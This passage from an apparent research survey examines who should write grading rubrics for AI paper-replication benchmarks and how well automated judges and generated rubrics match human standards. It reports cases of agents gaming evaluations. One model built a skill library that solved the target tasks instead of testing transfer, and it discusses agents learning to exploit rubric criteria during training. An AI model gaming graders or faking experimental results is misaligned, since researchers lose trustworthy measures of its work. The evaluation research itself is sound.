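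Two rubrics for the same paper would probably give somewhat different scores even if one person wrote both, though people may vary more or less than a language model does. If an author's rubric gave a submission 60% and an expert's gave it 50%, the gap could reflect the author's leniency or this variation. To separate the two, researchers would need many papers, and preferably more than one rubric from each kind of writer for at least some of them.

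## Rubrics written by independent experts

An independent expert knows the field but did not work on the paper. UniPat AI used such experts for PaperBenchX. A benchmark that uses them can include papers whose authors are unwilling to help. The expert has to work from the published text, which prevents some rubric errors and causes others.

### What independence gains and loses

An outside expert gains nothing if the paper replicates, so they have no reason to leave a doubtful result out of scope or give it little weight. They can still have conflicts of interest, for example if they work on a rival method or for the company whose agent the benchmark will grade.

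An independent expert who hasn't looked at the original code also has only the information the agent has, so unlike an author, the expert can't write an unpublished setting into a criterion.

Outsiders can also find errors that the authors don't know about and so can't point out to a rubric writer. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent researchers who reran a large set of economics and political science papers found coding errors in 25% of them. In a separate study of housing discrimination, the code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Correcting this changed the main findings significantly.

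On the other hand, an outside expert can't supply details that the paper leaves out, and may misread what it does include.

Independent experts also have less authority than a paper's authors to say which results are central. They have to judge importance from the abstract and the space each experiment takes up, but an experiment may fill a page only because a reviewer asked for it.

Using an independent expert doesn't fully solve the problem of forgotten steps either. An expert from the same field probably has the same habits as the paper's author, so both may forget a step such as rescaling the data.

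### One expert, with or without reviewers

Hiring one outside expert to write the whole rubric costs the least, but then nobody can tell which criteria another expert would also have written and which reflect one person's taste.

Reviewers can catch some of these problems. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports in answer to open questions. Three people worked on each of its 101 tasks. One expert wrote the task and its criteria, a second commented until the two agreed on a version, and a third independently reviewed the result and made final changes. This produced 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per task.

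Sharma and colleagues did not let language models draft any criteria, because people who only check a model's draft may anchor on it. Human reviewers who start from a colleague's draft could also anchor on it and, like PaperBench's authors, may overlook missing criteria.

The benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 28 hours per task and slightly more than an hour per criterion. At that rate per criterion, the average PaperBench rubric would take about 450 hours. Many replication leaves are narrower and should be quicker to write, but having three people review every leaf would still take a lot of time.

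The experts in ResearchRubrics had strong STEM backgrounds and skill in designing tasks, and they worked only on domains they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each task. That level of expertise is probably enough for a question about consumer products or business planning. A replication rubric needs someone who can judge whether code with 64 bins is an acceptable substitute for code with 32, and a generalist often can't. Specialist knowledge may not be enough either, since OpenAI had trouble training people to write rubrics.

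Parts of the ResearchRubrics format would work well for replication. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and a weight of ±4 or ±5 marks it as mandatory. A replication rubric could make the main results mandatory and report them separately, so that a high total could not hide a missing result. Negative weights deduct marks for specific faults, and a replication rubric could use one to penalize a results file that the agent typed in by hand.

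Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of criteria affects grading. They compared model judges' verdicts with human experts' using the F1 score, which is 1 when the two agree perfectly. With a met/not-met scale, the best judge for each of the three systems they tested scored between 0.72 and 0.76. For HealthBench, the closest comparison in medicine, they cite a score of 0.709.

Short examples in the criteria raised agreement slightly, from between 0.70 and 0.73 without them. When a language model expanded the experts' wording, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. Replication rubrics could easily include such examples, but an example can make a criterion stricter if the judge treats it as the only acceptable answer.

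None of these figures measures whether two experts would choose the same criteria. Every judge can mark a clear criterion the same way even if it describes something that doesn't matter to the paper.

### A panel whose members write separately

In a panel, several experts write their criteria without seeing one another's, then reconcile them. This is better at finding omissions than reviewing a single draft, because each expert starts from the paper.

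How much a panel helps depends on how it reconciles its members' lists. Suppose three experts each have a 30% chance of overlooking a given requirement, independently of one another. If the final rubric includes everything that any member wrote, the chance of missing the requirement is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If it includes only what at least two members wrote, the chance is 21.6%, not much better than the 30% with one expert.

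But including everything also lets in every member's mistakes. If only one member wrote a criterion, it is therefore better for the panel to check it against the paper than to vote on it. The 2.7% figure is optimistic, since experts with the same training will often overlook the same things.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind, although its five experts are personas played by a language model. Each persona separately proposes objectives for the task. The method merges these into one list and gives each objective a weight and a label for how central it is. Each persona then rates every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3, which exposes criteria that serve no objective or only a minor one.

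Human experts could follow the same steps. Agreeing on the objectives first would suit a replication rubric, because the top levels of the tree determine how much of the score each branch gets. Five people would also be a stronger check than personas played by one model, since the personas probably share many blind spots.

HealthBench shows how experts disagree when there are many of them. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the benchmark has 5,000 conversations about health, and its developers worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The physicians wrote the rubrics.

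*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines disagreements among physicians over whether a response met a criterion. Physicians differed little in how strictly they marked overall, and about 82% of the variance was specific to the case. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect, multiplying the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. If replication is similar, panel members will disagree more where the paper leaves something out, and a clarification from the author would settle some of these disputes, but not most, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variance. These physicians were also marking responses against existing criteria, so experts who write criteria could disagree for other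 reasons.

Pooling several experts' criteria can also produce overlap. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests for this by making a response pass or fail one criterion and checking whether its results on other criteria in the same rubric also change. Criteria overlapped more in the expert-written rubrics than in any of the generated ones. Of the expert-written criteria that responses initially passed, 53% overlapped with at least one other, as did 29% of those they initially failed.

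Some overlap is legitimate in a replication rubric, since an agent that never implements a method can't run it either. But if two panel members describe the same requirement in different words and both leaves stay in the rubric, a submission gains or loses the marks for it twice.

### Criteria from an existing reproduction report

In the third arrangement, a benchmark's builders take the list of results to check from a report that independent researchers published after trying to reproduce the paper. Those researchers chose the results while working on the paper for their own reasons, before the benchmark existed.

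REPRO-Bench does this for 112 social-science papers. It tests whether an agent can judge if a paper is reproducible, so the agent does not have to write the experiments itself. The agent receives the paper, the original researchers' code and data, and a list of major findings. It then gives the paper a score from 1 to 4:

- 1 means that the major findings are irreproducible.
- 2 means that the code has minor errors or inconsistencies, but the major findings hold.
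- 3 means that there are only minor problems of presentation, such as rounding.
- 4 means that the major findings are fully reproducible.

Most of the papers, 92 of them, come from a project in which 347 social scientists reproduced 110 papers. The rest come from another series of reproduction reports, a database of retracted papers and posts on Twitter/X. The benchmark's builders could never have paid for that much expert work themselves, but relying on it limited them to papers that someone had already reproduced. They also required a running time of under two hours.

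Each paper's list of major findings consists of the tables, figures and statements that the reproducers checked. The lists average five findings and range from 1 to 19. One consists of just a table and a figure. A list may omit an important result because the reproducers found it hard to check and skipped it.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues took both the findings and the correct scores from the reports. The lead author read each report and wrote a first version, which the other four team members checked until all five agreed. They thought this task left little room for opinion.

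Even so, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026, *PaperRepro*) later found errors in 13 of the 112 instances, or about 12%. They had noticed some suspicious labels while studying the failures of an agent they built for the benchmark, and then audited the whole set. Three of them independently reviewed each suspected error and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Problem | Instances | Correction |
|---|---|---|
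| The list included items that the code and data did not support | 6 | Removed the items |
| The score reflected problems with results outside the list | 3 | Changed the score to cover only the listed items |
| The score contradicted the report or the available files | 4 | Changed the score |

All three problems could affect a replication rubric based on a report. An unsupported item is like a rubric leaf that no submission can pass. The scope is mismatched when the reproducers' overall verdict depends on a result the rubric omits. The wrong scores show that copying from a good report can introduce errors. In one type of error, the benchmark marked a paper as reproducible although necessary data was missing.

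The reviewers also had a stake in the outcome, because they were evaluating their own agent, PaperRepro. On the corrected benchmark, its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 50.9%, a gain of seven correct answers. The three other agents they compared gained one or two each. The corrections changed the scores of only seven papers, the same number as PaperRepro's gain, although the removal of unsupported items may have contributed to that gain.

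An agent's larger gain doesn't show that the corrections were biased, because a more accurate agent should gain more when wrong answers are removed from the key. But people who start from their own agent's failures are more likely to find errors that lowered its score than errors that raised it. Corrections would be more convincing if they came from reviewers who had not seen any agent's answers, because reviewers need to be independent of the agents' scores as well as of the paper's authors.

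Reproduction reports are also more useful for writing result-match leaves than code-development leaves. The social scientists mostly reran the original code on the original data, so their reports can show which results are obtainable and how closely a rerun matches the paper. They contain less information about what an agent must do when it writes the code from scratch, so someone still has to write the code-development leaves.

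### Can experts set the conditions in advance?

An expert who writes a rubric before seeing any submissions has to anticipate what will matter. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such rubrics match the experts' later judgement. In its benchmark, an agent receives a scientific paper and must write a follow-up in a direction that a scientist has chosen. The benchmark covers 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and ten scientists took part.

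Lee and colleagues recruited the scientists from each source paper's first or last authors, so they were not independent of the papers. The study is therefore evidence about experts writing in advance, and only indirectly about outsiders.

Each scientist proposed a direction and stated the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into a task description and draft rubrics, which the scientists then edited line by line, making 112 edits in total.

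Some edits made the criteria less tied to one implementation. A draft criterion for a paper on modelling forces between atoms required a particular software setting, and the scientist replaced that setting with the physical condition that an isolated atom has zero energy. Another draft accepted only one narrow literature as motivation for a new method, and the scientist widened it to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. Other edits made vague conditions exact, such as changing success on a "vast majority" of five test functions to success on at least four. An outside specialist could probably have made many of these changes too.

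After nine agents had attempted the tasks, the scientists read three AI-written follow-ups to each of their papers, without knowing which agent had written them, and answered three questions about each follow-up. Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate points, then checked whether the rubrics covered each point and, if so, whether the automated grading agreed with the scientist.

| Question to the scientist | Points raised | Covered by the rubrics | Agreement on covered points |
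|---|---|---|---|
| Did the submission meet the follow-up direction? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer point out? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it near the original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Lee and colleagues finished the rubrics before the scientists saw any AI-written paper, yet the rubrics matched all 41 of the scientists' verdicts on whether a submission had met its direction. But the scientists had set the conditions and edited the rubrics themselves, so this mainly shows that they stuck to their own standards, whereas an outside expert's rubric would have to match someone else's.

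The 41 verdicts may also all have been negative, since none of the benchmark's 135 submissions met all the conditions. In that case, a rubric that failed every submission would match the verdicts perfectly. A convincing test would include some submissions that the scientists considered successful.

Coverage and agreement both fell as the questions became more about overall merit. On quality and impact, the rubrics covered about 55 of the 73 points, and the grading agreed with the scientist on about 35 of the 73. One scientist complained that the papers did not "tell a story". Another thought a submission summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two criteria on this, but the judge passed both because the paper discussed plenty of earlier work.

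This decline matters less for replication, where graders don't judge whether the agent's work is original or well presented. The question about meeting the direction is the closest to what they do assess. But replication rubrics also include judgements of merit, such as whether a partial result captures the paper's main finding, and experts may find these just as hard to settle in advance.

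## Rubrics written by language models

Having language models write rubrics would take far fewer hours of skilled work than relying on authors, outside experts or panels, but in 2025 OpenAI found that models could not write adequate rubrics. Models have improved a lot since then, and researchers now use generated rubrics to train and grade replication agents, but there is still little direct evidence on how accurate these rubrics are.

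### OpenAI's early trials

Starace and colleagues tried to automate rubric writing while building PaperBench. They found frontier models such as o1 to be "excellent partners for understanding and summarizing papers", but the models struggled to produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, even with a lot of prompt engineering. These experiments were preliminary, and Starace and colleagues give no error rates.

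Writing a rubric leaves much less room for error than summarizing a paper, because a complete rubric must include details that a good summary can omit, such as an ablation. PaperBench's rubrics are also long, so a model that got 95% of its leaves right would still write about 21 faulty ones in a rubric of average size, not counting any it left out.

People could correct the faulty leaves, but Starace and colleagues found generated rubrics hard to review and revise because they are complex. They suggest two other ways to share the work. In the first, people take part while the model is writing. For example, a person could approve the top two levels of the tree before the model fills in the leaves, which would settle the scope and most of the weighting while there is still little to read.

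In the second, a model criticizes a rubric that people have written. This seems the safer of the two, because a bad suggestion wastes about a minute of a reviewer's time, while a bad leaf in a generated rubric distorts scores until somebody finds it.

Starace and colleagues also point out that rubrics could be less finely divided if judges were more reliable. A judge trusted to decide whether an encoder matches the paper's description would not need a separate leaf about 32 bins. There would then be fewer leaves for the model to write and for people to check. But the judge would also make decisions that nobody had written down, so reviewers could no longer find mistakes in them by reading the rubric.

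### The first systematic test

In July 2026, Hong and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic evaluation of generated rubrics for paper reproduction. They argue that one reason to use a rubric is that a model asked to compare a paper directly with a code repository is prone to hallucination.

They simplified the task by turning rubrics into checklists, then had two models generate rubrics in four settings. They measured how similar the generated criteria were in meaning to those of the reference rubrics, and compared the scores that each kind of rubric produced.

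In the augmented settings, where the models had extra help, their rubrics produced scores much closer to those from the reference rubrics, and the best setting came close to a human baseline. The criteria became only modestly more similar to the reference criteria.

Two rubrics can produce similar scores even when their criteria differ, because a good submission tends to do well on any sensible list of requirements. Suppose one rubric requires the code to load the right dataset and another requires it to use the right learning rate. A careful agent will probably pass both and a careless one may fail both, so the two rubrics can rank the agents identically without sharing a criterion.

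Agreement on scores may be enough for a leaderboard, but not for learning which parts of a paper an agent failed to replicate, since that depends on the individual criteria. Two rubrics that agreed about every earlier agent may also disagree about a new one. For example, an agent that learns to write correct code but still doesn't run the experiments would score well on a rubric made up mostly of code criteria and badly on one that emphasizes results.

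Hong and colleagues also found that the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, biased towards high scores and less adapted to the paper's field.

The first two faults may be connected. Suppose a reference checklist has ten equally weighted items, with five on code, two on runs and three on results. A submission that passes all the code items, one run item and none of the results scores 60%. If a model splits each code item into four, the checklist has 25 items and the same submission passes 21, scoring 84%. The longer checklist contains no false items, but it gives code, the easiest part of the work, four times as much weight relative to runs and results.

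This can't happen in the same way in a weighted tree, where dividing a node into more leaves doesn't change that branch's share of the score. A checklist is easier for a model to write, but it needs weights or separate totals for code, runs and results to avoid the problem. Excessive detail doesn't always make a rubric lenient, since splitting the result items instead would lower the score. But methods sections list many settings, so a model that turns every detail into a criterion will probably produce mostly code criteria.

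The bias towards high scores matters more when submissions have to reach a pass threshold than when they are only ranked. If three submissions deserve 30%, 40% and 50%, and a generated rubric gives them 50%, 60% and 70%, the rank correlation is perfect even though every score is 20 points too high. On a benchmark with a pass threshold of 90%, like PaperBenchX, the same error would make a submission that deserved 75% count as a full reproduction. Anyone comparing a generated rubric with a reference rubric should therefore report the average difference in score as well as the correlation.

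The variation among PaperBench's own rubrics helps explain the third fault. In the rubric for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves concern execution, because the paper repeats its experiments over many configurations. But in the rubric for the paper on what language models forget, nearly all the leaves concern code. A model that used much the same outline for both papers would misjudge at least one of them.

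These results are a clear advance on 2025, but they don't show that models can now do what o1 could not. OpenAI wanted complete trees that it could use without extensive repair, while Hong and colleagues asked for checklists and got their best results in settings that gave the model extra help. Their finding about scores is also relative to the reference rubrics, so a generated rubric that reproduced the scores of a flawed reference would look accurate. To reduce this risk, *Rubricon* (2026), a study of rubric generation for other kinds of task, first reviewed many of the expert rubrics in each dataset intended as a reference, and left out many other datasets.

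### How Replica generates its rubrics

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained with generated rubrics. The team built 310 replication tasks, called Replica, from 100 papers on machine learning and on scientific uses of AI. In each task, an agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce one figure. The scores were used to train the team's own agent, Faraday, a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 as a coding tool.

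The process has five steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the figures that show results, matches each with its caption and removes it from the PDF. The researchers inspect every task by hand and discard the bad ones, such as those where part of the figure is still visible.
2. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task, following a short general prompt that the researchers wrote. It doesn't see the figure.
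3. The agent attempts the task without seeing the rubric.
4. GPT-5.5 grades the attempt. It has ten minutes to examine the code, the record of the agent's work and the original figure, and it can rerun the code.
5. The judge gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, and the average is the overall score.

The five dimensions are how closely the new figure matches the original, how well the work supports the paper's scientific claim, whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with scientific integrity.

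Unlike in PaperBench, the researchers define a good replication once, in the general prompt, and the model applies that definition to each figure. The model therefore can't leave out an assessment of the paper's claim, although it can misinterpret the claim. The rubric also leaves much more to the judge, which gives five scores on a continuous scale instead of hundreds of pass or fail marks.

Falck and colleagues tried the simpler method of giving the judge the same instructions for every task, and found that the judge was less consistent. Averaging eight gradings with the general instructions reduced the noise only as much as averaging three with task-specific rubrics. Gradings with the task-specific rubrics also agreed slightly better with human rankings. Less noise is useful in training, but consistency doesn't show that a rubric is accurate, because a flawed rubric can produce the same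 mistake every time.

#### Why the model doesn't see the figure

Falck and colleagues hide the figure from Claude so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claims. If Claude could see the figure, it might write criteria about axis ranges, formatting or exact values, and an agent running a smaller experiment could fail these even after confirming the claim.

The drawback is that a rubric writer who reads only the text misses results that appear only in a figure. If the text says that a method "scales well" but the figure shows that it stops improving after a certain point, the writer can't include a criterion about the plateau. The judge sees the figure and might notice that the agent's version has no plateau, but the rubric has no criterion for that error.

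*PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, has DeepSeek-V4-Flash write some criteria from the research question alone and others from the question and a reference answer. The developer of a replication benchmark could generate both kinds, using the figure in place of the reference answer. The developer could use the first kind to decide what the agent must test and the second to check the direction and shape of the result, after removing criteria that concern only presentation.

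#### Why the agent doesn't see the rubric

PaperBench also hides its rubrics, because an agent that had read them could work through the criteria instead of replicating the paper. Falck and colleagues also worry that an agent in training would learn to exploit particular criteria.

Hiding the rubric gives less protection in training than in a one-off test. Faraday never reads the rubrics, but training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. All the rubrics come from one model and one prompt, so if they share a weakness, such as giving too much credit to long, careful-sounding explanations, Faraday can learn to exploit it from the scores alone. The 68 test tasks cover fields that Faraday didn't train on, but their rubrics come from the same source and the same judge applies them, so good results on them don't rule out this problem.

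One experiment makes simple exploitation of the judge less likely. Falck and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 by itself and had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its instructions 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final instructions listed the faults the judge had found, yet the scores hardly improved. If knowing what the judge liked were enough to score well, these instructions should have closed more of the gap with Faraday. Training might still teach habits that are hard to put into a prompt.

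#### Why there are five dimensions

An agent can produce the right figure without doing the experiment. One of the papers describes Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills by exploring a game, and the figure shows whether these skills help with tasks Voyager hasn't seen. In its best attempt at this task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the library itself and included skills that solved the target tasks. It never tested whether learned skills transfer, but a judge that compared only the figures might have accepted the attempt. The third dimension is meant to catch this.

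Two of the five dimensions being averaged, use of the budget and integrity, don't measure whether the result was replicated. An attempt that reproduced nothing could therefore score 40% by getting full marks for both. Rewarding them makes sense in training, where the aim is to encourage good scientific habits, but in a benchmark it would be better to report them separately.

Most of the original experiments are too large to run in an hour on part of a GPU, so the general prompt also tells Claude to reward a faithful smaller version. What counts as faithful depends on the field. Falck and colleagues asked authors from four of the papers to comment on Faraday's attempts, and one commented that "the problem selected is probably too easy". A model writing a rubric from the paper alone may lack the information to determine how far an experiment can be scaled down before it stops testing the claim.

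#### A good training signal can be a poor score

Some rubric errors have little effect on Faraday's training. For each task, the training method compares eight attempts and reinforces the better ones. If a rubric scores all eight attempts 15 points too high, the error has almost no effect because the differences between them stay the same. On a benchmark, the same rubric would overstate every agent's performance by 15 points. Faraday's improvement therefore suggests that Replica's rubrics can often rank better attempts above worse ones, but it is little evidence that a particular score, such as 70%, accurately measures performance.

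Averaging several gradings also doesn't remove errors that come from the rubric. In the coding study mentioned earlier, scores varied far more between one model's rubrics than between repeated gradings. If that also holds for replication, a developer would do better to generate three rubrics and grade once with each than to grade three times with a single rubric. The variation matters less in an average over hundreds of tasks because differences between individual rubrics largely even out, though any tendency the rubrics share, such as a bias towards high scores, remains.

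### Generated and human rubrics on other tasks

Researchers have compared generated rubrics with human ones far more often for chatbots and research assistants than for replication. The most direct comparison is *RubricBench* (2026), which contains 1,147 pairs of model responses from existing preference datasets, human judgements of which response in each pair is better, and human-written rubrics to compare with generated ones. Judges picked the better response more often with the human rubrics than with the model-written ones. Because the responses and the judge were the same in each comparison, the difference must come largely from the criteria.

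The gap may be larger or smaller in replication. A chatbot's user often leaves most of what they want unsaid, so the rubric writer has to infer it. A paper states its methods and results at length, which should make a model's job easier. But a replication rubric is much longer, and it has to measure how much of a paper someone has replicated, which requires more precision than choosing the better of two responses. A rubric could miss half the requirements and still favour the better response in most pairs.

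Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, describe three ways a plausible generated criterion can fail. It may not distinguish good answers from bad ones, it may reward an optional style, or it may penalize a valid alternative strategy. All three can occur in replication rubrics. Nearly every submission would meet a criterion that the repository contain a README file, a criterion on how the agent organizes its code would reward style, and the earlier criterion requiring a simulation would penalize a valid alternative.

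Their remedy is to test each criterion before adding it to the rubric. A model writes pairs of artificial responses for the criterion, and the method drops criteria that fail to separate good responses from bad, are too specific or concern only style. The resulting rubrics had the best average accuracy on five collections of preference tests. The method would be harder to use for replication, where an artificial submission may need hours of computing. But a developer could apply it to code-development leaves with little computing by writing a correct and an incorrect version of a single function.

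Other studies give the model more information to work from. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that unaided models write rubrics that match human ones poorly, and that showing them human rubrics for similar questions helps. For replication, this could help adapt rubrics to the field. But PaperBench has only 20 papers across 12 topics, so a model writing a rubric for a new paper would often have one related example or none.

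*FinAutoRubric* (2026) has experts guide a language model in writing rubrics for financial research. Its evaluation scores eight responses to each question with the generated rubrics and with an expert's, then measures how well the rankings agree and how much the scores differ on average. On one of three benchmarks, its scores were closer to the expert's than those of all five competing methods, and its rankings agreed better than those of four. Its advantages on the second benchmark were within the noise, as was another method's slight lead on the third. The results are consistent with expert guidance helping, but they don't show that it helps reliably.

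The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that a rubric below a certain quality is worse than no rubric. This is quite plausible for replication. A judge without a rubric might notice that an agent skipped the paper's main experiment, but a judge following a rubric that omits the experiment has no reason to look for it. A developer who wants to use generated rubrics should therefore check that they improve on general instructions, as Falck and colleagues did, before asking whether they match an expert's.

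### Criteria that work for only one model

A rubric may also depend on the model that wrote it. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi had language models devise their own criteria for judging text and then score text with them. The criteria were clear and suited to the task, and each model applied its own fairly consistently. Different models agreed with each other less, though GPT-4o did better on this than open models such as Llama. Scoring was less reliable on tasks that depended on facts and knowledge.

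A model that writes the criterion "the evaluation is sufficiently thorough" may apply it consistently, while another model applies a stricter or looser standard. Testing the rubric only with the model that wrote it would then wrongly suggest that the criterion is clear. The survey concludes that generating a rubric once and applying it to all models is a mistake.

A benchmark can't follow that conclusion literally, because agents' scores couldn't be compared if each agent had its own rubric. The developer can instead give several judge models the same rubric and submissions, then rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagree. The judges should agree on many replication criteria, because a requirement such as 32 bins leaves little room for interpretation. They are most likely to disagree about whether a trend matches the paper's or a smaller experiment is faithful to the original, and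 these criteria matter most to the result. The weaker performance on factual tasks also calls for caution, since replication depends heavily on technical facts.

### When related models write, judge and compete

Replica relies on a small number of closely related models. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubrics and GPT-5.5 judges the work. Faraday uses GPT-5.5 to write its code, and it competes against agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. PaperBench had a milder form of this problem, because OpenAI's o3-mini judged OpenAI's o1, but people wrote its rubrics.

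The overlap can distort scores in several ways. If the writer and the contestant come from the same family, they may have the same gaps. For example, if neither accounts for the rescaling a paper's data needs, the rubric will omit that step and the contestant will lose no points for skipping it. If the writer and the judge are related, the judge may interpret vague criteria as the writer meant them, which hides the vagueness. A judge related to the contestant may accept mistakes it would have made itself.

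This can happen without a model deliberately favouring related models, and hiding the agents' names from the judge would not prevent it. The result is also hard to detect because every part of the system is consistent with the others.

Replica's results show how difficult it is to tell whether a model's rubrics favour related models. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday scored 6% higher than Claude and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 on the test tasks. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it rated Claude's work slightly above its own, which suggests that it wasn't strongly biased towards itself. But a model related to Claude wrote the rubrics, and any advantage Claude gained from that could have outweighed a bias in the judge. The ranking would also look like this if Claude were better than GPT-5.5. Faraday's lead is harder to explain by its relationship to the rubric writer or the judge, since it is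 a trained version of a Qwen model, but it was the only one of the three agents trained on scores from these rubrics and this judge.

The most direct way to measure the effect is to change who writes the rubric and grade the same submissions again. As an invented example, suppose that models from two families, A and B, each write a rubric for every paper, and that a judge from neither family gives agents from both the following average scores.

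| | Rubrics by a model from family A | Rubrics by a model from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from family A | 60% | 52% |
| Agent from family B | 50% | 50% |
| A's lead | 10 points | 2 points |

If each family's rubrics give its own agent the same home advantage, A's measured lead is its real lead plus that advantage in the first column, and its real lead minus that advantage in the second. A's real lead is then the average of the two measured leads, or 6 points, and the home advantage is 4 points. With only the first set of rubrics, A would have appeared to lead by 10 points.

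Researchers could vary the judge in the same way. The cost would be manageable because the agents wouldn't have to run again. Two rubric writers, two judges, two agents and PaperBench's twenty papers would require 160 gradings. These would come to about $10,600 at the cost per grading that Starace and colleagues estimated, not much more than a single run of o1 on the whole benchmark.

Models from different companies probably share some blind spots, since they are trained on much of the same text. If both rubric writers omit the rescaling step and both agents skip it, the table will show no home advantage even though the scores are too high. Using several model families reduces the bias towards any one of them, but finding omissions they share requires someone who knows how the experiment works, or a submission with a known fault that the rubric should catch.

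## Why testing the judge does not test the rubric

Developers who grade with an automated judge usually check how well its grades match human graders' grades. A close match shows only that the judge applies the criteria correctly. The benchmark's scores may still be inaccurate, because the criteria themselves may be wrong.

### How JudgeEval works

Starace and colleagues built a test of this kind, called JudgeEval, to choose a judge for PaperBench. They wanted an automated judge because they estimated that an expert would take 12 hours per submission and cost about $1,200. The test has four steps:

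1. The team collects partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. Some are written from scratch, and others are modified versions of the original authors' code.
2. People grade each replication on every leaf of the paper's rubric. Their pass and fail marks serve as the correct answers.
3. The automated judge grades the same leaves one at a time. For each leaf it reads the paper, the addendum, some of the preceding criteria and the submission's files. If the files are too long to read together, the judge ranks them by relevance and reads at most ten.
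4. The team compares the judge's marks with the human ones.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the judge passed that the human graders also passed. Recall is the share of items the human graders passed that the judge also passed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows the 2025 results, averaged over the papers.

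| Judge | All leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the judge because it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. But o3-mini was weakest on code-development leaves, where the agents of 2025 earned nearly all their marks.

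F1 doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. Suppose human graders pass 50 of 100 equally weighted leaves. One judge passes 70 leaves, including 48 of those 50, and another passes 35, including 34 of the 50. Both have an F1 of 0.80, but the first gives the submission 70% and the second gives it 35%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each checklist line.

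No later scores on JudgeEval have turned up. Inspect Evals, a public library of AI evaluations, has its own version of Starace and colleagues' benchmark. The examples in that version's December 2025 documentation still use o3-mini as the judge.

A newer model doesn't always agree more closely with human graders, even though today's models are much stronger than o3-mini. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests agents on replicating social and behavioural science, compared two judges with human graders on 128 checkpoints. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.66 with the human scores, and the newer GPT-5's at only 0.53.

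The same judge can also make more errors on one agent's work than on another's, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds. In that study, correcting an agent's scores with error rates measured on a different agent was sometimes worse than leaving them alone. Some of JudgeEval's submissions are edited versions of the authors' code, which may look quite unlike what a current agent writes. The 2025 figures may therefore not apply to current agents, even with the same judge.

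### A perfect judge with a faulty rubric

JudgeEval's human graders decide whether a submission meets each criterion as written. They don't decide whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, how much it should count or what the rubric has left out. Any mistake in the rubric on these points is therefore built into the answers used to test the judge.

In the first section's example, a submission that skipped the ablation deserved 75%, but the rubric's writer forgot the ablation leaf. A human grader would correctly pass all four remaining leaves, and so would a perfect judge. The judge would have an F1 of 1, but the submission would still score 100%.

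The judge's F1 would be just as high on the version with an unfounded methods leaf, because the human grader and the judge would both fail the submission on that leaf. The F1 calculation doesn't use the rubric's weights, so bad weights can't lower the score either.

The error in a score is the sum of two parts:

- The judge's part is the score this judge gives minus the score a perfect judge would give with the same rubric.
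- The rubric's part is the score a perfect judge would give with this rubric minus the score the submission deserves.

JudgeEval measures only the judge's error, which can cancel out an error in the rubric. Suppose the judge, using the rubric that omits the ablation, wrongly fails the leaf for method A, which is worth 25%. The score drops from 100% to 75%, which is what the submission deserves. A perfect judge would raise the score back to 100%, which is 25 points too high.

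Judge accuracy can rise when a rubric gets worse. To mark a leaf such as "removing the component lowers average accuracy in every setup", the judge has to find and compare many numbers. If the writer replaces this with a more lenient criterion, such as "a file of ablation scores exists", the judge will rarely make a mistake. A developer who rewrites criteria until the judge agrees with human graders should check that each criterion still tests the result.

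*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when model judges used a rubric to grade answers to benchmark questions, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Judges that agree this closely would probably also agree on scores if the rubric left out an experiment.

Testing the rubric requires labels that don't depend on its criteria. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) starts with outputs labelled correct or flawed as a whole, then measures the share of correct outputs that a rubric passes and the share of flawed ones that it rejects. On this measure, the rubric that omits the ablation would miss a flawed submission even with a perfect judge.

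### How well models apply a single criterion

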